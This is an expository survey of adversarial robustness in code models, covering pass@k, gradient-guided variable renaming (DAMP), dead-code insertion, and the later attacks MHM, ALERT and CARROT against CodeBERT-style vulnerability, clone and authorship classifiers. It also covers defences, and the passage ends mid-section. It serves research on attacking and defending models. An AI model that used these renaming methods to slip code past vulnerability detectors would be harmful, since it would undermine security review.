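# Adversarial Robustness of Code Generation Models to Meaning-Preserving Changes in Prompts and Code

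## What does it mean for a code generator to be robust?

A code generator is a model that writes code from a prompt. It is robust if its programs stay correct when someone changes the prompt without changing the task, for example by rewording the description, renaming a function, or rearranging the surrounding code so that it still does the same thing. Researchers call such a deliberate change a perturbation. They study perturbations because programmers phrase requests and choose names in many different ways, while a benchmark usually tests a model on only one version of each task.

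The change can be very small. In *ReCode*, the first robustness benchmark for code generators, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) gave CodeGen-16B-mono, a leading open model of the time, a Python function to complete. The prompt contained the function's opening line, with the name `remove_lowercase`, a one-sentence instruction to remove lowercase substrings from a string, and three worked examples, such as "PYTHon" becoming "PYTH". The model added a line that keeps only the capital letters, and passed. Then they renamed the function `removeLowercase`, a switch between two common naming styles, and changed nothing else. The model now wrote code that returns the whole string in lowercase, which is nearly the opposite of the task and contradicts all three examples.

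### Prompts, tests and pass@k

A function's name is one of many parts of a model's input that can be changed. The prompt for a single function usually has a signature (the name and parameters) and a docstring (the natural-language description inside the function, often with sample inputs and outputs). It may also include helper functions, or the first half of the function, which the model must finish. A coding agent, a model that works on a repository over many steps, starts from a bug report and the entire codebase.

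Unit tests check generated code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the expected ones. Three benchmarks recur throughout this literature. HumanEval, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. MBPP, from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* by Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), has 974 short, crowd-sourced, beginner-level tasks with three tests each. *SWE-bench*, by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), has 2,294 real issues from 12 Python repositories. A patch succeeds if the tests for the issue now pass and the tests of existing behaviour still pass.

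The usual score is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues draw n programs for each problem, count the c that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that k programs picked from the n, without replacement, are all wrong. With 3 correct programs out of 10, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 0.92. Estimating pass@5 as one minus the failure rate to the power k gives 0.83, which is biased. The choice of k matters for robustness because a model that is only occasionally right can still score well when k is large. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Robustness studies therefore mostly report pass@1, which equals c/n. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*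 (2026) points out that pass@1 matches the situation of a developer who takes the model's first suggestion.

### From labels to programs

The study of robustness in code began with classifiers, models that pick one answer from a fixed set. Their failures are easy to recognise because the label changes. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes` in a sorting routine, and a model that had labelled the routine "sort" then labelled it "contains". *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) defines a classifier as robust if its prediction stays the same. It also defines a stricter, certified form of robustness, which guarantees that no adversary can alter the prediction by changing up to r identifiers, the names a programmer has chosen for variables, functions and classes.

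A code generator can be robust even if its output changes, because a task has many correct solutions. If a model answers a reworded prompt with a loop instead of a one-line expression, both programs can be correct. Chen and colleagues made this point against scoring programs by their resemblance to a reference solution. They found that wrong programs often scored higher on BLEU, a measure of text overlap, than programs equivalent to the reference. *Code Roulette* (2025) studied how typos, synonyms and paraphrases in prompts alter generated code. Under heavy typing errors, similarity to the code from the clean prompt fell to about 0.3, on a scale where identical code scores 1. This shows that the code changed substantially, but not how many of the programs stopped working.

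So the definition has to go through the tests. Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, wrote Δ(x) for the set of valid modifications of an input x, and required a model that predicts types to give the right label, or abstain, under all of them. Put tests in place of the label and let Δ(x) stand for the set of modified prompts. If G(x) is the program that model G writes for prompt x, and T is the test suite for the task, then

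$$G \text{ is robust at } x \iff G(x') \text{ passes } T \text{ for every } x' \in \Delta(x)$$

By convention, Δ(x) includes the unmodified prompt x, so a model that fails on every version of a task is consistent but not robust. Also by convention, if a perturbation renames the function, the tests call it by its new name. An adversarial example is a member of Δ(x), found by searching, on which the model fails although it succeeded on x. `removeLowercase` is not strictly an adversarial example, because it came from a fixed rule rather than a search.

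In work on images, Δ(x) allows changes too small for a person to see. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) observed in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* that any edit to code is visible, so they instead required changes to preserve the program's behaviour. They also limited how many transformations the adversary may apply in a row. Even with one transformation, the set is too large to search exhaustively, since a function with n arguments and a vocabulary of V possible names allows roughly Vⁿ ways to rename the arguments.

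### Worst case and average

The definition above is a worst-case one, and a single bad variant is enough to violate it. A gentler question is how often the model fails when the variant is random. Since most models produce their output with some randomness, write p(x′) for the chance that the program for x′ passes:

$$\text{worst case} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{x' \in \Delta(x)} p(x')\Big] \qquad \text{average} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \Delta(x)}\big[p(x')\big]$$

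If every task had a hundred equally likely variants and the model failed on exactly one variant of each, its average accuracy would be 99% and its worst-case accuracy zero. Measured gaps are smaller but still large. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attacked code2seq, a model that predicts the name of a Java function from its body and scored 41.4 on F1, a measure of overlap with the true name. Renaming a parameter at random lowered its score by 0.3 points, while using a name chosen by a search lowered it by 4.7. Inserting a print statement lowered it by 3.8 points when the change was random and 10.2 when it was chosen by a search. Testing only random changes would have made parameter names seem hardly to matter.

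Researchers often draw a handful of random variants and require the model to pass on all of them. Wang and colleagues use five for each kind of perturbation. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) adds a looser score that requires success on only some of the five. Sampling noise alone can lower the strict score. A model that passes each variant with an independent probability of 90% will pass all five only 59% of the time, even if the five prompts are identical. Wang and colleagues remove this noise by making the model always choose its most likely next token.

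Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents in *A Jagged Frontier*, keeping the agents' randomness and measuring it. They ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 rewritten versions, then compared the two averages. In this setting, a single failure after a rewrite doesn't prove that the rewrite caused it, because the agent might have failed on the original too.

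Averages can hide the effects of perturbations, because perturbations sometimes help. If a model fails ten tasks it had passed and passes ten it had failed, its average doesn't change. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* therefore counts tasks that go from pass to fail separately from those that go from fail to pass. *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs* (2025) instead estimates the probability that a random perturbation changes any of its evaluation metrics, for better or worse.

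To find the worst variant, an attacker needs some information from the model. A white-box attack uses the model's internal gradients, which indicate how the output would shift if each part of the input changed slightly. A black-box attack uses only the outputs. The attacker tries a change, looks at the result and tries another. The two categories overlap somewhat because, as Yefet and colleagues note, an attacker without access to the model's internals can train an imitation of the model, attack that, and apply the results to the original. Random sampling uses no information from the model, and a feedback-guided adversary "can only do more damage," as Mahmud and colleagues put it, so the damage that random sampling finds is a lower bound.

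Whether the worst case or the average matters more depends on who is making the change. Yefet and colleagues considered a malicious developer who wants a detector to label malware as harmless. That developer will search for a change that works and needs only one, so the worst case matters more. A programmer who simply prefers the name `removeLowercase` isn't trying to fool the model, so the average over changes that people really make is closer to what that programmer will experience. Wang and colleagues studied only accidental changes, such as typos and switches between tabs and spaces. They left out attacks that use feedback from the model, partly because it is hard to keep the resulting prompts natural. Their scores combine the two approaches by taking the worst outcome among a few changes that were not chosen to be harmful.

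### When do two prompts mean the same?

All of this assumes that the members of Δ(x) pose the same task as x. For code, sameness can be defined exactly. Mahmud and colleagues call a transformation semantics-preserving if, on every possible input, the new program returns the same value or raises the same exception as the old one, has the same visible effects, and halts if and only if the old one does.

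No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave identically. Given any program A and input n, let P be a program that always returns 0, and let Q be a program that takes a number t, runs A on n for t steps, and returns 1 if A has finished by then and 0 otherwise. P and Q behave identically exactly when A never finishes on n, so an algorithm that could always decide equivalence would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (2025) contains a related theorem that no program can find, for every pair of inequivalent programs, an input on which they differ.

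Researchers rely on rewriting rules designed to preserve meaning, then run tests to catch mistakes. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 rules to three large Python projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and no test result changed. They note that this does not prove equivalence, because the tests have limited coverage.

Whether renaming a parameter preserves a program's meaning can depend on the language. Bielik and Vechev take a small JavaScript function that reads a colour code and rename its first parameter from `hex` to `color`. This is safe because JavaScript callers pass values by position, but Bielik and Vechev's type-prediction model still got the parameter's type wrong afterwards. Python callers can also pass values by name. For example, renaming `base` to `radix` in HumanEval's `change_base(x, base)` would cause an error in any code that calls `change_base(8, base=3)`.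 Mahmud and colleagues do not rename parameters, for this sort of reason.

Yefet and colleagues held that one can rename variables and add dead code, meaning code that never runs or whose result is never used, without analyzing the program. That is reasonable for the short, self-contained snippets they worked with, but it fails in a whole repository because a Python program can inspect itself. For example, a class that lists its own methods will also list a newly added one, even if nothing ever calls it.

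Natural language has no definition of sameness, so people have to judge whether two prompts mean the same thing. Wang and colleagues showed each of 150 pairs of original and perturbed prompts to five programmers. For 90% of the pairs, a majority judged the meaning exactly preserved. Agreement among the raters was moderate (a Fleiss kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The remaining 10% is large enough to matter. One automatic synonym replacement turned "all words which are at least 4 characters long in a string" into "all words which equal at least 4 character long in a chain", and failure on the second version is weak evidence that a model lacks robustness.

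Vague wording in the original prompt can also cause a model to fail. Austin and colleagues found that some MBPP descriptions were vague, such as one asking for the number of squares in a rectangle, and edited a subset by hand. On 100 tasks that appear in both versions, their model solved 63% with the original descriptions and 79% with the edited ones. When a description has two possible readings, a paraphrase may favour one and still be faithful to the original.

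### How far the tests can be trusted

Tests are also used to judge whether a program is correct, and they sometimes accept wrong programs. The accepted solution to `remove_lowercase` keeps only capitals, so it also deletes digits and spaces, and no test caught this. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to HumanEval and exposed a significant number of wrong programs that the original tests had accepted. Tests for repository-scale tasks have the same problem. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed.

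Other tests are too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which found material flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI had picked tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. In one flawed task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) reports that three patches by Claude Opus 5.5 failed a task's original tests, but the same patches passed once the tests were repaired.

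Such errors do not necessarily cancel out in a robustness measurement, even though the same tests are used before and after the perturbation. Rewording an issue could lead a model to switch from one valid fix to another that lacks the name the tests expect, and measured robustness would fall even though both fixes are correct. A perturbation could also make the generated program fail on inputs that no test covers, and the score would not change.

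## How does DAMP find a renaming that changes a model's prediction?

Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs (DAMP) is the attack by Yefet and colleagues that renamed `array` to `ttypes`. It starts from a snippet that a model labels correctly and looks for a new name for one variable that will make the model produce a wrong label. The attacker can choose that wrong label in advance (a targeted attack) or accept any wrong label (a non-targeted attack). Their published code lets the attacker choose among 100,000 names, and trying them all would mean running the model 100,000 times for every variable. DAMP instead uses the model's gradients to pick a few promising names and runs the model only on those.

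### Why a name can't be nudged like a pixel

Attacks on image classifiers use the model's loss, which training minimizes. The loss is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. An attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, then makes each pixel slightly brighter or darker, whichever raises the loss.

This doesn't work for names. A model stores `array` as an integer, its position in the vocabulary, and uses the integer to look up a row of numbers called an embedding. If `array` is number 512, no name has the number 512.01. The derivative of the loss with respect to the integer is zero almost everywhere.

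An attacker could instead change the name's embedding slightly and then pick the real name with the nearest embedding. Yefet and colleagues object that this name isn't guaranteed to be the best choice. After a small change, the nearest name will usually be the original.

DAMP represents the name as a one-hot vector, written v̄. This has one entry for every name in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current name and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the embedding matrix by v̄ gives the same embedding e as the lookup did, but multiplication has a useful derivative. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss J has one entry for each name w in the vocabulary:

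$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \bar v_w} = e_w \cdot \frac{\partial J}{\partial e}$$

Here e_w is the embedding of w. A single backward pass therefore scores every possible name, and all of them are real names. If the variable occurs several times in the snippet, the gradient adds up the effects of all the occurrences.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) had already used the same derivative to choose single-character changes in news stories. Changing "mood" to "mooP" switched a classifier's label for a story about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech". DAMP adds targeted attacks and requires that the changed program still compile and behave as before.

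### The algorithm

Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and adjusts the weights. DAMP holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. For a targeted attack, it computes the loss as if the attacker's label, y_bad, were the correct one, and steps downhill:

$$v' = \bar v - \eta \cdot \nabla_{\bar v}\, J(\theta, c, y_{bad})$$

In this formula θ stands for the weights, c for the code and η for the step size. For a non-targeted attack, it uses the true label y and steps uphill:

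$$v' = \bar v + \eta \cdot \nabla_{\bar v}\, J(\theta, c, y)$$

The result v′ is no longer one-hot, since every name now has some value, positive or negative. DAMP takes the argmax, meaning the name with the largest value. One full step goes like this:

1. Choose a variable and write its name as a one-hot vector.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards to get the gradient with respect to that vector.
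3. Apply the update rule and take the argmax.
4. Check that no other variable already has the new name, then rename every occurrence.
5. Run the model on the renamed code. If the label has changed as the attacker wanted, stop.

If the new name does not change the label, DAMP can repeat the step from that name. It can also try the best k names at each step instead of only the best one. Together these options make a breadth-first search of width k, with depth equal to the number of steps. Yefet and colleagues used a width and depth of 2 for their main experiments, so the search tries at most six names, two in the first step and two more from each of those in the second. The search changes only one variable however long it runs, because each new name replaces the last one.

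The search may miss a suitable name because neural networks' loss functions have many local minima. For some snippets and target labels, there may be no suitable name. Since a failed attack could have either cause, it is weak evidence that the model is robust on that snippet.

DAMP also has a dead-code variant that leaves all existing names unchanged. It declares a new variable that the program never uses, gives it a random name, and then searches for a better name in the same way. Adding `int upperhexdigits;` to the end of the sorting routine made the model label the routine "escape" with a probability that rounds to 100%. Deleting unused variables before running the model could defend against this. Yefet and colleagues reply that detecting unreachable code is undecidable in general. That is true, but unused declarations are an easy case that many compilers already flag.

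Swapping two independent statements also preserves a program's meaning, but DAMP can't search over such changes, because they have no derivative.

### A toy example

The following model is made up, to show the arithmetic. It chooses between two labels, "sort" and "contains", and its vocabulary has four names. Each name has a two-dimensional embedding (x, y), and the rest of the snippet contributes a constant:

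$$s = 2\tanh x + 2\tanh y - 2.5, \qquad P(\text{contains}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The tanh function rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1. The variable is called `array`, with embedding (0, 0), so s is −2.5 and the model gives "contains" a probability of 0.08. The attacker wants the model to predict "contains", so the loss is −ln P(contains), which is 2.58.

At (0, 0), the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding is (−1.85, −1.85). The third column of the table shows the dot product of this gradient with each name's embedding. The estimated loss after a swap is the current loss plus the new name's entry minus the old name's entry, which is zero here.

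| Name | Embedding | Gradient entry | Estimated loss | True loss | True P(contains) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `array` | (0, 0) | 0 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 0.08 |
| `items` | (−1, 0.5) | 0.92 | 3.50 | 3.14 | 0.04 |
| `found` | (1, 1) | −3.70 | −1.12 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| `match` | (3, 0) | −5.54 | −2.97 | 0.98 | 0.38 |

With a step size of 1, the updated vector is (1, −0.92, 3.70, 5.54), and the largest value is for `match`. With a very small step, `array` would keep the largest value and the name would not change. But when the attacker renames the variable to `match` and runs the model, "contains" gets a probability of only 0.38, so the label is still "sort".

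The estimate was wrong because it is first-order. It extends the slope of the loss at `array` in a straight line to `match`, but the true function flattens out between them. Two of the estimated losses are negative, which is impossible for −ln of a probability. An image attack mostly avoids this problem by taking tiny steps, but one name can't be replaced with another in tiny steps. DAMP therefore needs the forward pass in step 5.

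A search of width 2 would also have tried `found`, which succeeds. A search of width 1 and depth 2 would have reached `found` on its second step. At `match`, the slope in the x direction is almost zero, and the recomputed gradient entries are −1.26 for `found`, −0.61 for `items`, −0.04 for `match` and 0 for `array`, so the next step leads to `found`.

Computing the true loss for every name would have found the answer immediately, and with four names this takes little computation. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared how much computation the gradient-based and exact methods need for text. A gradient-based search that keeps the b best candidates and makes r changes needs on the order of br forward and backward passes. Computing exact losses needs about brL|V| forward passes, where L is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet.

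### Results on three models

Yefet and colleagues attacked three trained models, all of which pick an answer from a list. None of them writes a program.

The first, code2vec, reads the body of a Java method and predicts the method's name, choosing from about 200,000 possibilities. Its test data came from 300 popular GitHub projects that were not in its training set. The other two, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, are graph neural networks, which represent a program as a graph and pass information along the edges. They read C# code with one variable blanked out and choose which of two to five variables belongs in the gap. DAMP renamed only an unrelated variable, never the right answer or the target. In one case, GGNN had correctly filled a gap with `DestinationType`. Renaming a local variable in a different method from `destination` to `scsqbhj` made the model choose `SourceType` instead. The two variables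 have the same type, so the code would still compile but would contain a bug.

The new name is gibberish because the two graph networks read names one character at a time, and DAMP computed its gradients over characters. Yefet and colleagues say the method can be applied to any neural model, but *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) notes that it can't attack CodeBERT and similar pre-trained models, which encode code differently.

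The experiments tested each model only on examples it had originally predicted correctly. For attacks that rename one variable, the table compares DAMP's success rates with those of random names (random characters for the graph networks) given the same number of tries.

| Model | DAMP, any wrong label | Random, any wrong label | DAMP, chosen label | Random, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 94.0% | 65.9% | 17.2–89.6% | not tested |
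| GGNN | 42.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 2.2% |
| GNN-FiLM | 16.5% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 3.8% |

The range for code2vec covers ten target labels drawn at random from the common ones. The "up to 89%" figure is for a single label, `mergeFrom`. The next highest was `init` at 52%, the lowest was `clear` at 17%, and the average was 39%.

Adding an unused variable declaration, a form of dead code, was less effective than renaming. It changed code2vec's answer to a wrong label about 78% of the time, compared with 45% when the unused variable had a random name. It produced the chosen label 17% of the time on average. Yefet and colleagues suggest that this is because an unused declaration affects only a small part of the model's input, while renaming a variable changes every place where it occurs.

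They give several possible reasons why code2vec was so much easier to fool than the graph networks. It is shallower, has about 350 million parameters compared with GGNN's 1.6 million, and chooses from far more labels. They did not test these reasons separately. The number of labels probably matters a lot for non-targeted attacks, because any other label counts as a success. An attack that changes the prediction from `remove` to `delete` succeeds even though a programmer might accept either name, whereas every wrong answer in the C# task is a bug.

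GNN-FiLM resisted DAMP better than GGNN did, even though DAMP took up to ten steps against GNN-FiLM and only three against GGNN. When GNN-FiLM passes information along an edge, it uses the nodes at both ends, while GGNN uses only the source node. Yefet and colleagues think this makes GNN-FiLM's predictions harder to change by altering a single node. They also think GNN-FiLM may rely more on the program's structure and less on its names.

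All of these attacks need the model's gradients. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) considers this impractical because companies usually run their models remotely and keep the parameters private. An attacker could instead attack an imitation of the model, but this only works if the adversarial examples carry over to the original. Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that they carry over between models trained on the same data, for instance from GNN-FiLM to GGNN, though a closer imitation of the target might do better. A name that worked on one snippet also usually failed on others. There were a few exceptions, such as the unused variable `introsorter`, which changed the prediction for several unrelated methods to "sort".

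### How much the gradient adds

With several tries per method, random renaming changed code2vec's prediction on two thirds of the methods. A single random name would change fewer predictions, but much of code2vec's fragility still shows up without using the gradient. On GGNN, random characters almost never changed the prediction, and using the gradient raised the success rate about elevenfold.

For targeted attacks on code2vec, the strongest baseline calculates the share of each name's occurrences in the training data that fall under the target label, then picks the name with the highest share. It requires the training data but no access to the model's internals. It beat DAMP on four of the ten labels, including `mergeFrom`, where it succeeded 91% of the time. Averaged over the ten labels, it succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 39% for DAMP. Renaming the variable to the target label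 itself worked 11% of the time.

*STRATA* (Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly, 2020) attacked code2seq, a method-naming model, without using gradients. In code2seq, words that appear often in the training data have longer embeddings, except for the most common words. The attack picks a random local variable and replaces its name with one of the 1,000 words with the longest embeddings, repeated five times. This lowered the model's F1 score from 42.5 to 31.6. Choosing frequent words instead, which requires no access to the model, lowered it to 32.8. The gradient-guided variable renaming by Ramakrishnan and colleagues had lowered code2seq's score by only 2.5 points.

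This comparison favours STRATA, because code2seq adds up the embeddings of the words in a name, so repeating a word five times makes the name's embedding five times as long. When Springer and colleagues used each word only once, on methods that had a local variable to rename, the score fell only from 36.9 to 36.2. They did not compare their method with DAMP, but their result may explain part of DAMP's success, because DAMP ranks names by a dot product, which grows with the length of the embedding. In the toy example, `match` came first largely because its embedding was the longest.

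### Defences and what they cost

Yefet and colleagues tried two kinds of defence on code2vec. Some filter the input before it reaches the trained model, and others require retraining. The table shows non-targeted attacks. F1 starts at 100 because the test set contains only methods that the original model named correctly. This puts the retrained models at a slight disadvantage, because the test set leaves out methods that only they would have named correctly.

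| Defence | F1 when not attacked | Renaming succeeds | Dead code succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 94% | 78% |
| Hide all variable names, without retraining | 80 | 0% | 0% |
| Hide all variable names, with retraining | 90 | 0% | 0% |
| Outlier detection | 98 | 26% | 3% |
| Adversarial training | 95 | 31% | 1% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85 | 86% | 69% |
| Vocabulary of 100,000 names | 99 | 97% | 80% |
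| Vocabulary of 50,000 names | 98 | 97% | 80% |
| Vocabulary of 10,000 names | 93 | 93% | 69% |

Replacing every variable name with an "unknown" symbol makes both attacks impossible because the attacker has no name to choose. But F1 falls by 20 points on the original model and by 10 on a model trained without names, so variable names evidently carry information about what a method does.

Limiting the model's vocabulary to the 50,000 or 100,000 most frequent names did not protect it from DAMP, which succeeded slightly more often than before. So DAMP doesn't depend on rare names, whose embeddings may be unreliable because the model has seen them too few times.

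Outlier detection replaces at most one variable name per snippet with "unknown". For each variable, it measures the distance between the name's embedding and the average embedding of all the other names and literals in the snippet. It replaces the most distant name if that distance exceeds a threshold, which Yefet and colleagues set to 2.7 using separate validation data. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also replaces more harmless names. Protection varied by target label. The success rate of attacks targeting `mergeFrom` fell from 90% to nearly zero, while the rate for `load` fell only from 44% to 40%.

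These tests assumed that the attacker knows the model but not the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could search only names close to the average. Suppose the other names in the toy example average out at (0, 0). The filter would then hide `match`, at a distance of 3, but let through `found`, which fools the model and is at a distance of 1.4. Yefet and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the filter, so the 26% in the table may understate what such an attacker could do.

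Adversarial training pairs each training example with a version that DAMP has just perturbed, and trains the model to give the right answer on both. This made training about three times slower. Adversarial fine-tuning takes less compute because it trains the model normally, then makes one pass over perturbed examples only. It did worse on every measure, losing 15 points of F1 and still failing under 86% of renaming attacks.

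To save time, training used perturbed examples from a single search step, while the attack at test time could take two. Ebrahimi and colleagues had made a similar compromise with their text classifier, applying all the character changes at once during training instead of searching for a good combination. Their adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 98% to 69%, and they attributed its remaining success mainly to the attacker being stronger at test time than in training.

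Bielik and Vechev found that adversarial training alone helped models that predict types much less, improving robustness by 0 to 7% depending on the architecture. Their attacker could combine many changes, while DAMP's could rename or add only one variable. They argue that the models are vulnerable because they read the whole program, so a change anywhere can affect every prediction. They therefore let the model abstain when uncertain and cut its input down to the parts that matter for each prediction. For example, to predict the type that a call to `parseInt` returns, a model needs the function's name and the number of arguments, but not the arguments' names. With these additions, robustness improved by 15% while accuracy stayed high.

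## What replaced DAMP for pre-trained models of code?

By 2022, research on adversarial attacks had turned to pre-trained models. Developers train such a model once on a large body of code, then train it further (fine-tune it) on labelled examples of one task. CodeBERT, the most common target, was trained partly to predict hidden tokens. GraphCodeBERT also receives a graph of how values flow between variables. In the work described here, both are classifiers that flag vulnerable functions, recognise two pieces of code that do the same thing (clone detection), or identify a program's author.

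### Can DAMP attack a model that reads subwords?

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* disputes Yefet and colleagues' belief that DAMP would work on any neural model. According to the paper, DAMP needs one-hot encoding, but CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT use byte-pair encoding, which splits an unfamiliar name into subword tokens. For example, `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`.

The objection is wrong as stated, because byte-pair encoding only determines which units the model reads. CodeBERT looks up an embedding for each subword, as code2vec does for each whole name, so an attacker can write the subword as a one-hot vector and compute the gradient the same way. DAMP had also already attacked names made of several units in GGNN and GNN-FiLM, which read names one character at a time.

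Subwords do make it harder to turn the gradient into a name. Suppose a name takes up m positions, with subword t_i in position i, and the attacker replaces each t_i with t′_i. The estimated change in the loss is

$$\Delta J \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(e_{t'_i} - e_{t_i}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial J}{\partial e_i}$$

where the last factor is the gradient at position i. With 50,000 subwords and three positions there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible names, but the estimate is a sum, so the attacker can pick the best subword for each position separately. The true loss isn't a sum. Three subwords that each look promising may do little together.

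Subwords create two more difficulties that don't arise with characters. First, if the attacker picks the subwords `ind` and `ex`, the tokenizer may merge them into the single token `index`, which has a different embedding. Second, a name with more subwords than the old one needs extra positions, for which the attacker has no gradient. Neither rules out the attack, since DAMP already runs the model on the renamed code and can discard names that don't work.

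*Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022) introduced CARROT, an attack that uses gradients to choose new names and dead code, and evaluated it on seven models including CodeBERT. Yefet and colleagues were therefore right in principle, though they never tested a subword model. But the gradient may not help much on CodeBERT, so later researchers may have lost little by giving it up. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that the version of CARROT that worked best on Transformers, the family that includes CodeBERT, renames identifiers at random.

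### MHM: random names with an acceptance rule

The Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, needs only the model's output probabilities. At each step it picks a variable or function defined in the snippet at random, draws an unused name at random from a vocabulary, and decides whether to keep the change. If p(x) is the probability that the model gives the correct label for program x, MHM accepts the renamed program x′ with probability

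$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{1-p(x')}{1-p(x)}\right)$$

The rule comes from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a general method of drawing samples by random steps. Zhang and colleagues want to draw each program with a probability proportional to 1 − p(x), so that programs the model gets wrong come up more often. The general rule also includes the ratio of the chance of proposing the reverse step to that of proposing the forward one. MHM draws names uniformly, so it treats the two chances as equal and the ratio drops out.

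MHM always accepts a new name that lowers p from 0.98 to 0.96, because the ratio is 2. If the name instead raises p from 0.96 to 0.98, MHM still accepts it half the time. Accepting some bad changes helps it escape a set of names that no single renaming can improve.

Zhang and colleagues used MHM to attack two models, neither of them pre-trained, that predict which of 104 programming problems a C or C++ program solves. The attack succeeded on 71.3% of programs against an LSTM, which processes code as a sequence, and on 92.1% against ASTNN, which processes its syntax tree. ASTNN was less robust even though it was more accurate on unmodified programs (98.2%, compared with 92.9% for the LSTM).

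### ALERT: names that a programmer might choose

MHM's names can look odd. In a C function that checks whether a buffer is empty, it renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. ALERT, the attack in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, fooled the same model by renaming `buffer` to `queue`. It works as follows:

1. Split each local variable's name into subwords and ask the pre-trained model to suggest replacements for each subword in context, as if it were hidden.
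2. Assemble 60 candidate names for each occurrence and keep the 30 whose embeddings are most similar to the original name's. Discard keywords and invalid names.
3. Replace each variable with an "unknown" symbol to see how far the target's confidence in the correct label falls. Rank the variables by this fall, added up over all their occurrences.
4. Go through the variables in that order, trying every candidate. Stop if the label changes. Otherwise keep the name that lowers the confidence most and go on to the next variable.
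5. If this greedy search fails, run a genetic algorithm. It starts from programs with one renamed variable each, combines the renamings of two programs or changes one name at random, and keeps the programs with the lowest confidence.

Step 2 compares whole assembled names, which addresses the problem of choosing several subwords jointly. Step 5 is included because the greedy search never revises a choice, and two names may work together even if neither is the best choice on its own.

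The following table shows success rates on examples the models had classified correctly. The baseline is MHM restricted to ALERT's candidate names, so the comparison tests the search and not the choice of names.

| Task | Target | Restricted MHM | Greedy search only | Full ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection (C) | CodeBERT | 35.7% | 49.4% | 53.6% |
| Vulnerability detection (C) | GraphCodeBERT | 55.2% | 72.0% | 77.0% |
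| Clone detection (Java) | CodeBERT | 20.1% | 23.2% | 27.8% |
| Clone detection (Java) | GraphCodeBERT | 3.4% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| Authorship (Python) | CodeBERT | 19.3% | 30.3% | 35.8% |
| Authorship (Python) | GraphCodeBERT | 32.1% | 46.8% | 61.5% |

The vulnerability detectors were only about 64% accurate on a binary task, so many of their correct predictions may have been narrow enough for a small change to reverse. The clone detectors were about 97% accurate and much harder to fool. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference, since the authorship models were about 90% accurate and still failed often under attack. Like code2vec, they chose among many labels (66 authors), and their test set had only 132 files.

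Four programmers rated the name changes in 100 short C functions on which every attack had succeeded. They scored from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each new name looked natural and kept the original meaning. ALERT averaged 3.95, while the original MHM averaged 2.18 according to the paper's introduction and 1.86 according to its results section. The restricted MHM scored only slightly below ALERT, so the candidate list accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

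How much naturalness matters depends on who will see the code. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* argues that reviewers would reject badly named code, and cites a finding that 21.7% of patches in the Eclipse and Mozilla projects failed review because of bad names or broken coding conventions. An attacker who only has to get past an automatic scanner can ignore naturalness, and doing so can also make the attack more effective. In a comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, CARROT's random renaming had a higher success rate than ALERT in three of the six combinations of task and model.

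### CARROT, CODA and GraphCodeAttack

CARROT searches by hill climbing, which keeps a change only if it makes the model do worse. It can rename identifiers and insert dead code, such as a loop with the condition `false`. It needed an average of 192 runs of the target model and 2.4 seconds per adversarial example, while MHM needed 457 runs and 5.8 seconds.

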